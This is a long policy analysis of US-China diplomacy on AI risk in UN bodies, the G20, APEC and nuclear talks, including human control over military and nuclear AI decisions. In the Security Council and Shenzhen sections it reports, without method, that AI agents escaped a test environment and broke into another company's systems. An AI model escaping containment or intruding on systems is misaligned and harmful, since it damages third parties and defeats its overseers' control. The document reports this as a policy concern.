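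The least flattering explanation is that UN meetings spare China from close questioning. In a bilateral meeting, American experts can ask how a Chinese laboratory tests its models or what software feeds an early-warning system. In a UN debate, each ambassador reads a statement and nobody has to answer it. McGuire's account of the 2024 Geneva talks, where American technical experts met Chinese diplomats, is consistent with this explanation, as is China's refusal of nuclear talks among the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. But China accepted the Lima sentence bilaterally, and in September 2026 it agreed to a bilateral AI dialogue and an incident channel, which would invite such questions, so avoiding them is probably not its main aim.

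China also supports some AI texts made outside the UN. In February 2025 it signed the declaration of the AI Action Summit in Paris, which France organised with India. The declaration's priorities, according to Bruun and colleagues, include wider access to AI, innovation, jobs and sustainability. Some safety groups thought it so weak on risk that they urged governments not to sign. Sixty-two states signed, but the United States and Britain did not. Similarly, China endorsed only the least demanding document at the military summits. China seems to care less about whether a text belongs to the UN than about whether it promotes development and avoids constraining China's own systems.

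### The American objection since 2025

Under Biden, the United States used the UN to promote its own ideas about AI. It led resolution 78/265, and Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, chaired a Security Council meeting on AI in 2024. But on 24 September 2025, President Trump's science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*).

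According to Bruun and colleagues, the reasoning is that central control would stifle innovation and help authoritarian governments to use AI for their own ends. The concern about authoritarian governments is older than the Trump administration. Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reported that when the Security Council first met on AI risks in 2023, the United States warned against using AI to censor or repress people, while China said that the technology should not become a "runaway horse". An American official of either party could reasonably worry about global rules that China and Russia had helped to write.

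In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, presented the administration's alternative, a Declaration on AI Opportunity, at a Washington summit of partner countries. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he wanted governments to treat AI mainly as an opportunity rather than something to restrict. He contrasted "innovation sovereignty", the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, with the idea that each country should own every layer of its technology. Jia's digital sovereignty is about which products a country may choose. Both governments are courting the same countries, and each says its approach protects those countries' independence.

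Kratsios also argued in September 2026 that governments cannot govern a technology they don't understand. He wanted the Council and similar bodies to share best practices that help countries build their own expertise. Each country's representatives would then write its laws. As evidence that the United States was acting at home, he cited government work with AI companies on testing new models and clearinghouses for fixing software vulnerabilities (MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*).

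National legislation is a sensible way to address many AI risks, since a legislature can punish a company and the General Assembly can't, but it works poorly for incidents that cross borders. If an American company's agent breaks into a Chinese power company's network, Beijing can't determine from American law whether the break-in was an attack. The administration seems to accept this, because it agreed on an incident channel with China in the same week that Kratsios spoke. It objects to international bodies with authority over AI, but apparently not to coordination between governments.

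As with the military AI exchanges in Geneva, the fear of a global regulator is more reasonable as a prediction than as a description of the UN's current powers. Kratsios himself described a future risk when he said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance" (Anews' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026)).

### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

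The General Assembly created both of its civil AI bodies in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence on opportunities and risks, but doesn't recommend policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, academics and civil society. Costa Rica and Spain ran the negotiations, and the Assembly adopted the result without a vote. Bruun and colleagues point out that both bodies deal only with non-military AI, and that the UN keeps this subject clearly separate from military AI.

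The United States could therefore have voted against the panel and the Dialogue before either existed, but it didn't. A month later, the day after Kratsios's speech, the United States stayed away from the Dialogue's launch. Ma Zhaoxu attended for China and called the resolution a significant step forward (Ma, 2025, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*). Early in 2026, the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members. How the United States voted on the appointments is unconfirmed, but that vote would indicate its view of the panel better than its silence in August does.

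The panel's members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and serve in a personal capacity, independent of governments. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair it. Its preliminary report came out a week before the first full Dialogue and warned that current safeguards can't keep up with the growth in AI's capabilities. The panel makes no rules, but it could propose the common threshold for AI incidents that Triolo recommends, which China and the United States might accept more easily from an independent panel than from each other. Nobody has asked the panel to do this, and its mandate would exclude military incidents.

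The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. Xinhua's *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (2026) reports that participants called for moving from abstract ethics to practical measures. Jia, speaking on the theme of "bridging AI divides", asked governments to treat the UN as the main channel and concentrate on capacity-building. Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the scientific panel, said that developing countries generally lack the ability to evaluate models, audit their safety and set standards. He spoke as a panel member, not for his government, but he also praised China's capacity-building work through the UN.

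It is unconfirmed whether the United States sent anyone to the Geneva meeting, or what it did there. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Brookings, 2026), a background paper for a dialogue later that month, judges that the summer's summits showed the two countries moving further apart. The next session is due in New York in May 2027, where an American absence would be harder to overlook.

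Song's point about evaluation suggests that training officials to test AI models could serve both countries' agendas. A country that can't test models can't report dangerous ones, so the training would reduce risk as well as being what China calls capacity-building. It would also fit the American idea of sharing best practices, and the Chinese resolution already encourages training courses and policy exchanges. Such training is probably the easiest risk measure for a civil UN forum to adopt, but it would do little about the risks between China and the United States, which can both already test models.

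### The Security Council on 23 September 2026

France called the Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026, one day before Trump received Xi at the White House. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, two leading American AI companies, spoke at the meeting. So did Bengio and Clément Delangue, whose company, Hugging Face, hosts AI models. Delangue described how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems that summer. He said that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to defend itself because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools.

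Amodei made the most specific requests. He suggested narrow agreements that every UN member could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). He also wanted common standards for testing models and, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), an international system for reporting serious safety incidents. In the published accounts, neither government responded to these proposals individually.

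Kratsios rejected "new global governance structures" and said fast progress was no reason to pause. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States led China "by a lot" and would stay ahead. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with even Xi's position. But Kratsios also said the United States was committed to diplomacy on emerging technology, which left some room for agreements that create no new institution.

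Fu was no more conciliatory, accusing "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony". dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* took this as a reference to the United States. Fu said exclusive groups would split technical standards and leave systems unable to work together, which would itself endanger global security. He wanted better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders, and action against terrorists and criminals who misuse AI.

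Fu's speech also addressed military AI. He said that every state should develop it cautiously and responsibly, avoid strategic misjudgement and an arms race, and ensure that humans always have the final power to decide. This appears wider than the Lima sentence because it covers all military AI and is addressed to every country. It is also weaker, because no other government joined the statement and it doesn't specify which decisions it means. A state could let software choose and rank targets, have an officer approve the list, and still meet this standard.

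The day after Fu's speech to the Security Council, Xi told Trump at a bilateral summit that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. China thus stated much the same principle in both settings, so these statements don't show that it commits itself more readily in multilateral ones. The clearest difference is that Fu attached the principle to a long list of complaints about American conduct.

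| Occasion | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/265, March 2024 | Led it | Did not block it |
| Resolution 78/311, July 2024 | Did not block it | Led it |
| Paris summit declaration, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed |
| Resolution 79/325, August 2025 | Did not ask for a vote | Did not ask for a vote |
| Launch of the Global Dialogue, September 2025 | Stayed away | Welcomed it |
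| First Global Dialogue, July 2026 | Unconfirmed | Asked for the UN to be the main channel |
| Security Council, September 2026 | Rejected new global structures | Called for a global framework with broad support |

### What each government would have to give up

Amodei's example is a good test of what a UN risk measure would require each government to give up, because it is hard to oppose on its merits. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already bans biological weapons, so a ban on making them with AI would mostly spell out an existing duty. The Security Council also has a model in its resolution 1540 of 2004, which requires every state to have laws that stop terrorists and other non-state groups from getting nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution could require laws against helping anyone to make a biological weapon with AI.

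The United States would write its own law under such a resolution, as Kratsios wants. Its main concession would be giving up its position that UN discussions of AI may not end in international rules. The most likely obstacle is follow-up. Resolution 1540 set up a committee that receives national reports, and this administration would see a committee on AI as the start of a regulator. The sponsors could ask an existing body to collect the reports, or drop the reports altogether, but then nobody would know whether a country had passed the law.

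The drawback for China would be that a resolution on biological weapons has no natural place for capacity-building or export controls, the subjects it raises at nearly every UN meeting on AI. China would have to support a rule on risk without getting anything on access to technology, so it might ask for a paragraph on non-discriminatory access. The sponsors could offer to reaffirm paragraph 6 of resolution 78/311, which the United States let through in 2024, but Washington is less likely to accept that wording now that Chinese diplomats attack its export controls so openly.

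China and the United States could even disagree over what to call the technology, because Trump hopes other countries will adopt the term "superintelligence". A UN resolution has only one text, so the two governments couldn't each use their own term as they did in September 2026.

An incident-reporting system would be harder for both governments to accept. The United States would have to let an international body receive reports about American companies, and some of those reports might describe how a model escaped its test environment. China would have to report on its own companies, and could no longer respond to questions about a Chinese model by talking about trade barriers. Both might accept a short list of contact points, which the UN could keep without receiving any reports. That would be far less than Amodei asked for, but it might still help two governments with no channel of their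 own.

The civil forums can't deal with human control of nuclear use, so a sponsor would have to take it to the First Committee or the Security Council. In the Assembly, the narrowest option is the Lima sentence on its own, without resolution 80/23's demands about command systems. China would give up very little in substance, since Xi has already agreed to the words. It might have to vote differently from Russia on nuclear weapons, as it has apparently done on military AI in general. The United States has also accepted the words, but to vote for them it would have to treat the Assembly as a suitable place for countries without nuclear weapons to endorse a promise about American ones, which it refused to do in 2025.

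## The G20 and APEC as settings for an AI risk statement

The G20 and APEC are economic forums, and their texts on AI have covered only civil uses. But in 2022 the United States, China and Russia all accepted a sentence against nuclear threats that the G20 adopted, so a nuclear promise there may be possible. The two forums' annual summits also give Xi and the American president a chance to meet privately, as Xi and Biden did in Lima.

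### How officials write a leaders' declaration

A leaders' declaration is the joint political statement that heads of government issue at a summit. Officials do nearly all the negotiating beforehand. In the G20 these officials, called sherpas, are the leaders' personal representatives and negotiate both the agenda and the final text (Diario Las Américas, *Cumbre del G20 en Doral*, 2026). APEC uses meetings of senior officials for much the same work.

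The host has more influence than the other members because it chairs the meetings, chooses the theme, controls the guest list and usually prepares the drafts. For the 2026 G20 summit, Trump asked Bessent to organise the agenda and made his economic adviser Kevin Hassett the American sherpa, according to NDTV Profit's *Trump Says He’ll Host 2026 G-20 Summit At His Doral Resort* (2025). The United States then declined to invite South Africa, a full member, because of a diplomatic dispute. South Africa belongs to the New Agenda Coalition, so it would probably have wanted disarmament language alongside any sentence on human control.

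A host can fairly easily keep a subject off the agenda, but getting the other members to accept one is much harder, as China found in Shenzhen.

### The nuclear sentence in the Bali declaration

The G20 leaders met in Bali, Indonesia, in November 2022, nearly nine months after Russia invaded Ukraine. The fourth paragraph of the G20's *Joint Statement—G–20 Bali Leaders' Declaration* (2022) contains this sentence:

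> The use or threat of use of nuclear weapons is inadmissible.

It is unclear who proposed the G20's sentence on nuclear weapons, but China had accepted the idea before the summit began. On 4 November Xi told the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, that countries should jointly oppose the use of nuclear weapons and threats to use them. On 14 November he met Biden in Bali, and the White House reported that both opposed nuclear use or threats in Ukraine. The G20 adopted very similar words two days later, without the reference to Ukraine. China has long had a policy of not using nuclear weapons first, so the sentence was easy for it to accept, much as the Lima sentence was later.

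Russia's agreement is harder to explain. Negotiations were arduous, mainly because of Moscow's reservations, according to La Prensa Latina's *Most G20 countries condemn war in Ukraine*. Peoples Gazette reported that negotiators had been unsure of getting any joint declaration, and that Russia's representative, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov, left hours before the others adopted it. But Russia didn't block the declaration, and at least three diplomats described its adoption as unanimous, according to Inquirer's *G20 leaders declaration says deplores Russian aggression against Ukraine*.

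The drafting probably made it easier for Russia to agree. The text attributes condemnation of the war only to "most members" and also records "other views and different assessments of the situation and sanctions". The nuclear sentence comes in a separate paragraph on international law and names no country. Russia denied that it was threatening anyone, so it could treat the sentence as a general principle, while Western governments could present it as a rebuke to Moscow. Blocking the sentence would also have left Russia defending nuclear threats after China had publicly opposed them.

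The wording of the Bali sentence is stronger than the nuclear-weapon states were willing to accept at the 2026 Review Conference, where France and the United States resisted much milder wording on the consequences of nuclear use. Because nuclear deterrence depends on a threat to use the weapons, the sentence, read literally, condemns the policy of all six nuclear-armed G20 members, including India. None of them abandoned deterrence. They could accept such strong wording because the declaration set no follow-up and each could assume that the wording applied to somebody else.

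The G20 repeated the sentence word for word in New Delhi in September 2023. The 2024 Rio de Janeiro declaration seems to have replaced it with a general promise to uphold obligations towards a world free of nuclear weapons. The precedent therefore lasted two summits, and the later wording no longer ruled out threats to use nuclear weapons.

A similar sentence on AI would be short and general, such as "Humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons." Russia would be the main obstacle, as it was at the Review Conference. In 2022, the war in Ukraine had made nuclear threats an urgent issue, and China, Russia's closest partner, had taken a public position on them. China has also accepted human control of nuclear use, but it has never publicly pressed Russia to do the same.

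A government that disliked the AI sentence could also quote the Bali text's statement that the G20 "is not the forum to resolve security issues". This is a reasonable objection to negotiating a detailed rule at the G20, but a weaker one to a single sentence, since the leaders included a sentence on nuclear weapons in the next paragraph of the same text.

### What the G20 and APEC have adopted on AI

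The G20's work on AI began under Japan's presidency in 2019. Ministers adopted non-binding AI Principles, which the leaders, including Trump and Xi, welcomed in Osaka that June. The principles came from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes the United States but not China. Through the G20, China thus accepted principles that the United States had already accepted at the OECD, and they weren't weakened much in the process. Under the principles, AI should be secure and safe throughout its use and have safeguards suited to the context, such as a capacity for human determination, but they don't specify which decisions must be left to people.

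APEC's main text on the subject is its AI Initiative for 2026–2030, which leaders adopted in Gyeongju, South Korea, in 2025. In its opening, they recognise AI's potential to "fundamentally reshape economies worldwide". According to NCAPEC (2025), an American business association, the initiative's aims include training workers and attracting investment in AI infrastructure. The main declaration from the same summit also treats AI as an economic matter. In it, the leaders mention the "profound and long-term implications" of AI and ageing populations, and encourage voluntary exchanges about using AI in customs and trade procedures (The Korea Herald, *Full text of 2025 APEC leaders' Gyeongju Declaration*, 2025).

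| Text | United States | China | Main content on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| G20 AI Principles, 2019 | Accepted | Accepted | Safety, fairness, transparency and accountability |
| G20 declarations, New Delhi 2023 and Rio 2024 | Accepted | Accepted | Support for the 2019 principles; human oversight among the issues to address |
| G20 declaration, Johannesburg 2025 | Boycotted the summit | Accepted | AI for development, especially in Africa |
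| APEC AI Initiative, 2025 | Accepted | Accepted | Growth, skills and infrastructure |
| APEC Shenzhen Outlook, 2026 | Accepted | Accepted | Praise for work on the 2025 initiative; misuse of new technologies |

None of these texts appears to deal with military AI or catastrophic risk. The New Delhi declaration came closest, since it contained both the nuclear sentence and a paragraph on AI that mentioned human oversight, but the two were in different parts of the document and the declaration did not connect them.

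Under both Biden and Trump, the United States has accepted most of the same G20 and APEC texts as China. Trump left South Korea in 2025 before the APEC leaders met, but his government still joined their declaration. GDN Online reported that analysts saw Washington's influence in the declaration because, unlike the previous year's, it did not mention multilateralism or the World Trade Organization. The administration will evidently accept a multilateral text on AI if it is voluntary, concerns economic growth and gives no new role to an international body.

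### How the AI wording shrank in Shenzhen

China had a year as APEC host to obtain something stronger. APEC's *Senior Officials Push for Practical Outcomes as Economic Pressures Mount* (2026) lists AI among the subjects on which China had proposed an outcome by August. Ministers had issued a statement on digital technology and AI in July, but it mostly covered public services, skills and "AI-empowered economic growth for all" (APEC (2026)).

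At the senior officials' last meeting, on 16 November, China proposed a leaders' statement on how the digital economy and AI could improve human well-being. The Egyptian outlet Elbalad News (2026) reported that the proposal also covered the risks of unsafe development. Three days later, the leaders instead adopted a statement on "emerging technologies" for jobs and prosperity.

Members of Taiwan's delegation told UDN (*APEC「深圳展望」出爐 提供應鏈韌性、AI合作等方向*, 2026) that China had hoped for consensus by the evening of 17 November, but that many economies still disagreed a day later, including over the terms "AI" and "SI", Trump's preferred name for AI. The delegation warned against treating this as a simple dispute between Washington and Beijing, and added that APEC negotiations often continue until the last moment.

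The published accounts of the main document, the Shenzhen Outlook, also differ over what to call the technology. TASS's *APEC to combat online fraud and AI-enabled crime* quotes English text in which leaders encourage action against "deliberate misuse of digital and emerging technologies for malicious purposes". UDN's Chinese summary and a Russian translation of a leaders' statement from Vesti (2026) both have "artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies" here. The negotiators may have chosen neutral English words to avoid the argument over AI and SI, and the translators may then have supplied the familiar term. We can't rule out that the reports drew on two different documents.

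The narrower scope seems more important than the missing name. "Unsafe development" would cover unintended harm, such as when agents escaped an OpenAI test and broke into Hugging Face, while "deliberate misuse" covers acts such as a criminal using a model to defraud people. The United States and China would need an incident channel most for accidents, and the sentence as reported leaves accidents out.

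The leaders did little more on AI than commend APEC's efforts to advance discussions, including through the 2025 initiative. ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026) contrasts this with expectations that China would use its presidency to promote AI regulation, and calls the subject an important point of contention with the United States. Elsewhere in the document, the members pledged to protect cross-border energy infrastructure, including power grids and submarine cables, according to City News Service's *APEC Leaders Adopt Shenzhen Outlook on Trade Digitalization, Supply Chains, AI* (2026). This pledge is probably more relevant to AI risk than its drafters intended, because it is close to Jiang's proposal to protect energy systems from AI attacks, although it does not specify who or what might attack the infrastructure.

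Chinese officials chose to call the document an "Outlook" instead of a "Declaration", a person familiar with the decision told Reuters. But Global Times' *Xi charts new blueprint for Asia-Pacific development at APEC meeting in Shenzhen* (2026) described a leaders' declaration that the meeting had adopted by consensus. A less formal title may have made agreement easier, or made a thin text look less like a failure. APEC leaders issued no joint statement in 2018, when the United States and China disagreed over trade.

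This is a fairly clear case of a text being diluted in a wide forum, although China's first draft is known only from a summary. It also somewhat supports the claim that China is more willing to act in multilateral settings, because China itself asked for wording on unsafe development, though it doesn't seem to have asked for anything about weapons.

### The Miami summit of December 2026

As of early December, the G20 leaders are due to meet on 14 and 15 December at Trump National Doral, Trump's golf resort near Miami. La Opinión's *EE.UU. anuncia visita de Xi Jinping para la cumbre del G20* (2026) reported that the State Department had announced on 12 November that Xi would come, but that Beijing had not confirmed it. Beijing still had not confirmed later that month, according to Diario Las Américas. Washington has also invited Vladimir Putin, who had not decided whether to attend. WLRN's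 *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026) still listed his attendance as an open question on 23 November.

The published plans for the 2026 G20 contain no item on AI risk. The American theme is "Growth through Deregulation, Energy Abundance, and Innovation", and Trump said the summit would focus on limiting regulation, affordable energy and new technologies. Fakty ICTV's *Коли саміт G20 2026 року* (2026) lists the trade ministers' topics as forced labour, equal tariff treatment, the use of food as leverage and excess industrial capacity. AI is on the programme of a public forum at Florida International University on 11 December, but the forum is separate from the leaders' negotiations.

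If the declaration mentions AI, the theme suggests a paragraph on adoption and investment. The United States, as host, could add a sentence on human control over the use of nuclear weapons without contradicting its own policy, since it has made that promise several times. But we think such a sentence is unlikely in Miami. The United States would have to raise nuclear weapons in a group it has just steered back towards economics, and it would need Russia's consent. Its vote against resolution 80/23 also makes such a sentence less likely.

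### A meeting beside the summit

A private meeting between Trump and Xi in Florida is more promising than the declaration. The two governments would need nobody else's agreement, and they could return to what Bessent says the leaders agreed in Shenzhen, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Putting this in writing would go further than the Lima sentence, and it would be a modest request if both leaders really agreed to it. UA.News' *US, Chinese and Russian leaders announce lower nuclear risks*, summarising CNBC, found no public report of an agreement on technological competition from their meeting. The three-power declaration from the same day, as Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* describes it, covers nuclear risks but not AI.

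Past practice supports using these side meetings. Biden and Xi met in person three times as presidents, always around a G20 or APEC summit. They discussed nuclear threats in Bali, agreed at Woodside to the AI talks later held in Geneva, and affirmed the need for human control in Lima. Trump and Xi used the 2025 APEC gathering to agree a trade truce. Ammon News' *APEC Leaders Agree in Joint Declaration to Enhance Global Trade* reports that Trump flew home promptly afterwards.

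The forum itself may have contributed little to these results. It sets a deadline, and it lets a leader travel to a rival's country without the political damage at home that a state visit would bring. That was useful when relations were poor and the two presidents met about once a year. By the end of November 2026, Trump and Xi had met four times in thirteen months. They decided on the AI dialogue when Trump visited Beijing and on the incident channel when Xi visited Washington, and neither visit was for a multilateral summit. A summit is therefore less useful for bringing the leaders together when they have other reasons to meet.

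A declaration by all members could still commit Russia, India, Britain and France together, which a bilateral sentence can't. Such a declaration probably needs a more sympathetic host. Britain takes over the G20 in 2027 and South Korea in 2028, and both endorsed the broad nuclear wording at the Seoul military AI summit. Vietnam hosts APEC in 2027, followed by Mexico, the main sponsor of resolution 80/23. Any of these hosts could ask for a sentence on human control, but Mexico would be asking in APEC, whose members have just had trouble agreeing on the word "AI".

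## Five-power talks refused and a three-power statement signed in 2026

In April 2026 China said it had "no interest" in nuclear talks that the United States had proposed for the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. In November Xi Jinping hosted Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, where the three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Neither the Shenzhen statement nor published accounts of the American proposal mention AI. But a joint commitment to human control of nuclear weapons would need a setting in which China is willing to discuss those weapons, and the two events give some idea of what that setting might be. Trump and Xi discussed AI at a separate meeting in Shenzhen the same day, and their governments have described that conversation differently.

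### What the United States proposed

Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, raised the proposal in the opening American statement at the Review Conference. Flatoff and Kimball report that he mainly criticised China, for building up its forces and for a prohibited nuclear test that the United States says China carried out in 2020. He then argued that all five states have duties under Article VI of the NPT, which obliges members to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. He said the United States had therefore proposed "multilateral strategic stability and arms control" talks.

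Yeaw's phrase covers both strategic stability talks, which need not limit the number of weapons, and arms control, which usually does. The published accounts give no agenda, venue or starting date for either.

Britain and France backed the idea on 21 May, the day before the conference ended. In a joint statement with the United States, they encouraged all five states to hold strategic stability talks "to promote mutual transparency and adopt concrete risk reduction measures". That sentence does not mention arms control, though the three governments also endorsed measures to build confidence that nobody is secretly testing nuclear weapons. They may have omitted arms control to make the talks easier for China to accept, and Britain and France may not have wanted to invite limits on their own, much smaller arsenals.

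Canada called the American proposal "historic". The Arms Control Association called it vague and could not see how it differed from the P5 process. It thought Washington was offering talks on how to keep deterrence from failing, not on disarmament. This criticism seems right to us. The administration had told Congress in March that it planned to work through the P5 process, so it may never have had a second forum in mind.

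A human control commitment or an incident channel would fit easily under "concrete risk reduction measures". But Jake Sullivan specifically asked for a human in the loop in his 2023 offer to the five powers, and there is no report that Yeaw did the same.

### Why China refused

Sun Xiaobo, China's director-general for disarmament, answered on 29 April. Without naming the United States, he accused "one certain country" of exaggerating the threat from others to justify spending trillions of dollars on its nuclear forces. He said the proposed dialogue was an attempt by the country with the largest arsenal to shift its "special and primary responsibilities" onto others.

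The sizes of the three arsenals give this argument some support. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads and the American and Russian ones at more than 5,000 each. The United States would have to give up nearly nine-tenths of its warheads to match China. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that China has long held that Washington and Moscow should make substantial cuts before asking it to accept limits.

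That is a good reason to refuse equal limits or a freeze at today's numbers, but a much weaker reason to refuse talks about risk, because a false alarm in a country with 600 warheads could still start a nuclear war. It also becomes weaker as China builds more warheads. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) cites a Pentagon projection that China will have 1,000 by the end of the decade.

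China has a better reason to be wary of "mutual transparency". An enemy that knew where every warhead was would have a far better chance of destroying an arsenal of 600 than one of 5,000, so openness is riskier for the state with the smaller arsenal, even if every state discloses the same things.

American missile defence adds to the worry, since a defence that could not stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survived a first strike. ECNS's *China, Russia urge nuclear-weapon states to abandon Cold War mentality* (2025) summarises a joint statement from May 2025 in which China and Russia condemned the planned American "Golden Dome" system and objected that it would support "kinetic and non-kinetic means" of stopping missiles before launch. Non-kinetic means would normally include cyberattacks, so the objection overlaps with the proposed ban on AI-enabled attacks against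 nuclear command systems. Five-power talks would have been an obvious place for China to raise this objection.

The United States and China mean different things by "strategic stability." Both used the phrase to describe their relationship after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. But as the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* points out, Wang Yi's version included respect for China's "core interests" and its path of development. An American official who proposes strategic stability talks probably has missiles and crises in mind, while a Chinese official could expect them to cover Taiwan.

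### The no-first-use treaty

China has proposed its own multilateral nuclear agreement, a treaty in which states would promise not to use nuclear weapons first. According to the Arms Control Association, this is part of why China objected on 14 May to a paragraph in the draft outcome document. The paragraph called on the nuclear-weapon states to "multilateralize" future arms control and to include every type of nuclear weapon, whether deployed or not.

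China already has a no-first-use policy, so the treaty would require little change from it. The United States and Russia would have to give up the option of using nuclear weapons first. The American proposal similarly suited Washington, which has already disclosed far more about its forces than Beijing has. Each government wants multilateral talks on the subject where the other would have to concede more.

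A no-first-use treaty would give only limited protection against AI errors. Suppose an American AI model mistakes a rocket launch for an attack, and the president fires nuclear weapons before anything has landed. He would believe he was retaliating, although the United States had struck first. To prevent this, the parties would also have to promise not to fire until they had confirmed a nuclear explosion. China itself might not want to make that promise, if the US Defense Department is right that China is building sensors that would let it fire on warning.

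The paragraph on arms control became milder after China objected. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the last draft called only for "constructive dialogue on the basis of mutual respect" and of acknowledgement of each other's security concerns. The final sentence of the five-power statement of January 2022, which TASS published in full in Russian, has almost the same wording. The president of the conference had apparently returned to words that China had already accepted, but the conference then failed over Iran.

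China's refusal is the clearest evidence so far against the claim that it is more willing to commit itself in multilateral settings. At the UN, it asks for every country to have a say in governing civil AI, where it has many supporters and would give up little. On nuclear weapons, it turned down talks with only four other countries. It did join them for the P5 consultations in New York that October, so it seems to have objected to an agenda that Washington had written and that might lead to limits on Chinese forces.

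On the day China objected to the draft paragraph, Trump was in Beijing, where he raised denuclearisation with Xi. He told reporters afterwards that he had received "a very positive response", but added that he did not want to say anybody had committed to anything.

### The declaration from Shenzhen

Trump, Xi and Putin met on 19 November 2026, alongside the APEC summit. It was the first meeting of the three countries' leaders and lasted about 90 minutes, according to World Journal's *美中俄峰會提4點「和平宣言」重申核戰打不贏也打不得*. Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full English text of their declaration, which has a short preamble and four points. The first three concern UN reform, supplies of refined petroleum, and the immunity of state officials from bodies such as the International Criminal Court.

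In the fourth point, the leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise that their countries "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The text contains nothing on AI, human control or nuclear command systems.

Ozimek compared the versions that the White House and the Chinese and Russian foreign ministries published, and found that they differed mainly in the order of the names. China and the United States can evidently agree on a single text when both want one. The shared text makes the declaration more solid than the Lima sentence or the September 2026 outcome on AI, for which Washington and Beijing each published their own wording.

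| | American proposal, April–May 2026 | Shenzhen declaration, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States | China, Russia and the United States |
| Subject | Strategic stability, transparency and risk reduction; also arms control in Yeaw's version | Nuclear risks and the spread of nuclear weapons |
| Starting date | None reported | None |
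| AI | Not reported | Not mentioned |
| China's answer | "no interest" | Agreed, as host |

The leaders set no date for the dialogue. JNS's *Trump, Xi and Putin issue ‘peace declaration’ at historic summit* reports that they also created no framework for arms control negotiations, and World Journal reports that the declaration gives no details of follow-up meetings. Wang Yi did promise that the three countries would keep coordinating at working level, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. The same article reports that Putin admitted the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

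China probably accepted the three-power dialogue after refusing the five-power talks because the text requires so little of it. The text doesn't mention arms control, cuts or transparency, and the duty to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons falls mostly on other countries. The membership may also have mattered, since China and Russia face three Western allies in the group of five but only the United States in the group of three. Under the consensus rule a majority can't outvote a minority, but the balance of numbers still affects who has to explain a refusal.

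The three powers agreed to less in 2026 than the five had in 2022. In the 2022 statement, the five had also promised to maintain and strengthen their national measures against unauthorised or unintended use of nuclear weapons. The three leaders did not repeat that promise, which is the natural place to mention AI, since a faulty model could contribute to an unintended launch. They added a dialogue, which so far has only been promised. This counts against the simple version of the claim that wider forums weaken texts.

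Xi asked for more in the meeting than the declaration contains. According to Kang, he proposed regular high-level exchanges and a crisis communication mechanism for the three powers. City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration* reports that Xi warned that mistrust could turn minor friction into a major conflict, and wanted the three to consult each other before acting on sensitive issues. A three-way crisis channel could also carry warnings about AI incidents, though there is no sign that Xi intended this. The proposal is some evidence that China is willing to act in a group. However, Chinese officials refused to answer an existing hotline in 2023, so whether they would answer a new one matters more than how many countries it connects.

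### What Trump and Xi agreed about military AI

Earlier the same day, Trump and Xi had met without Putin for about an hour. The claim that they reached an understanding on military AI comes from Scott Bessent, who described it to CNBC on 20 November. A Reuters report in The Straits Times quotes him putting it in three ways during the interview:

- humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes"
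- SI, the administration's name for AI, should not be "autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These are different commitments. Suppose a general orders an air campaign, and software then chooses each day's targets and sends drones to hit them. The campaign breaks the first version, because the software makes hundreds of military decisions with no human involved. It breaks the second if a single drone strike counts as a major action. It meets the third, because a human launched the operation.

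All three versions would cover an order to use nuclear weapons, since that is plainly a major operation, but none clearly covers the warning and decision-support software that shapes the order. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in the Lima sentence.

The narrowest version fits American plans best. In September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones, according to an Epoch Times report (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). The United States could build such a command and still have a human launch every major operation.

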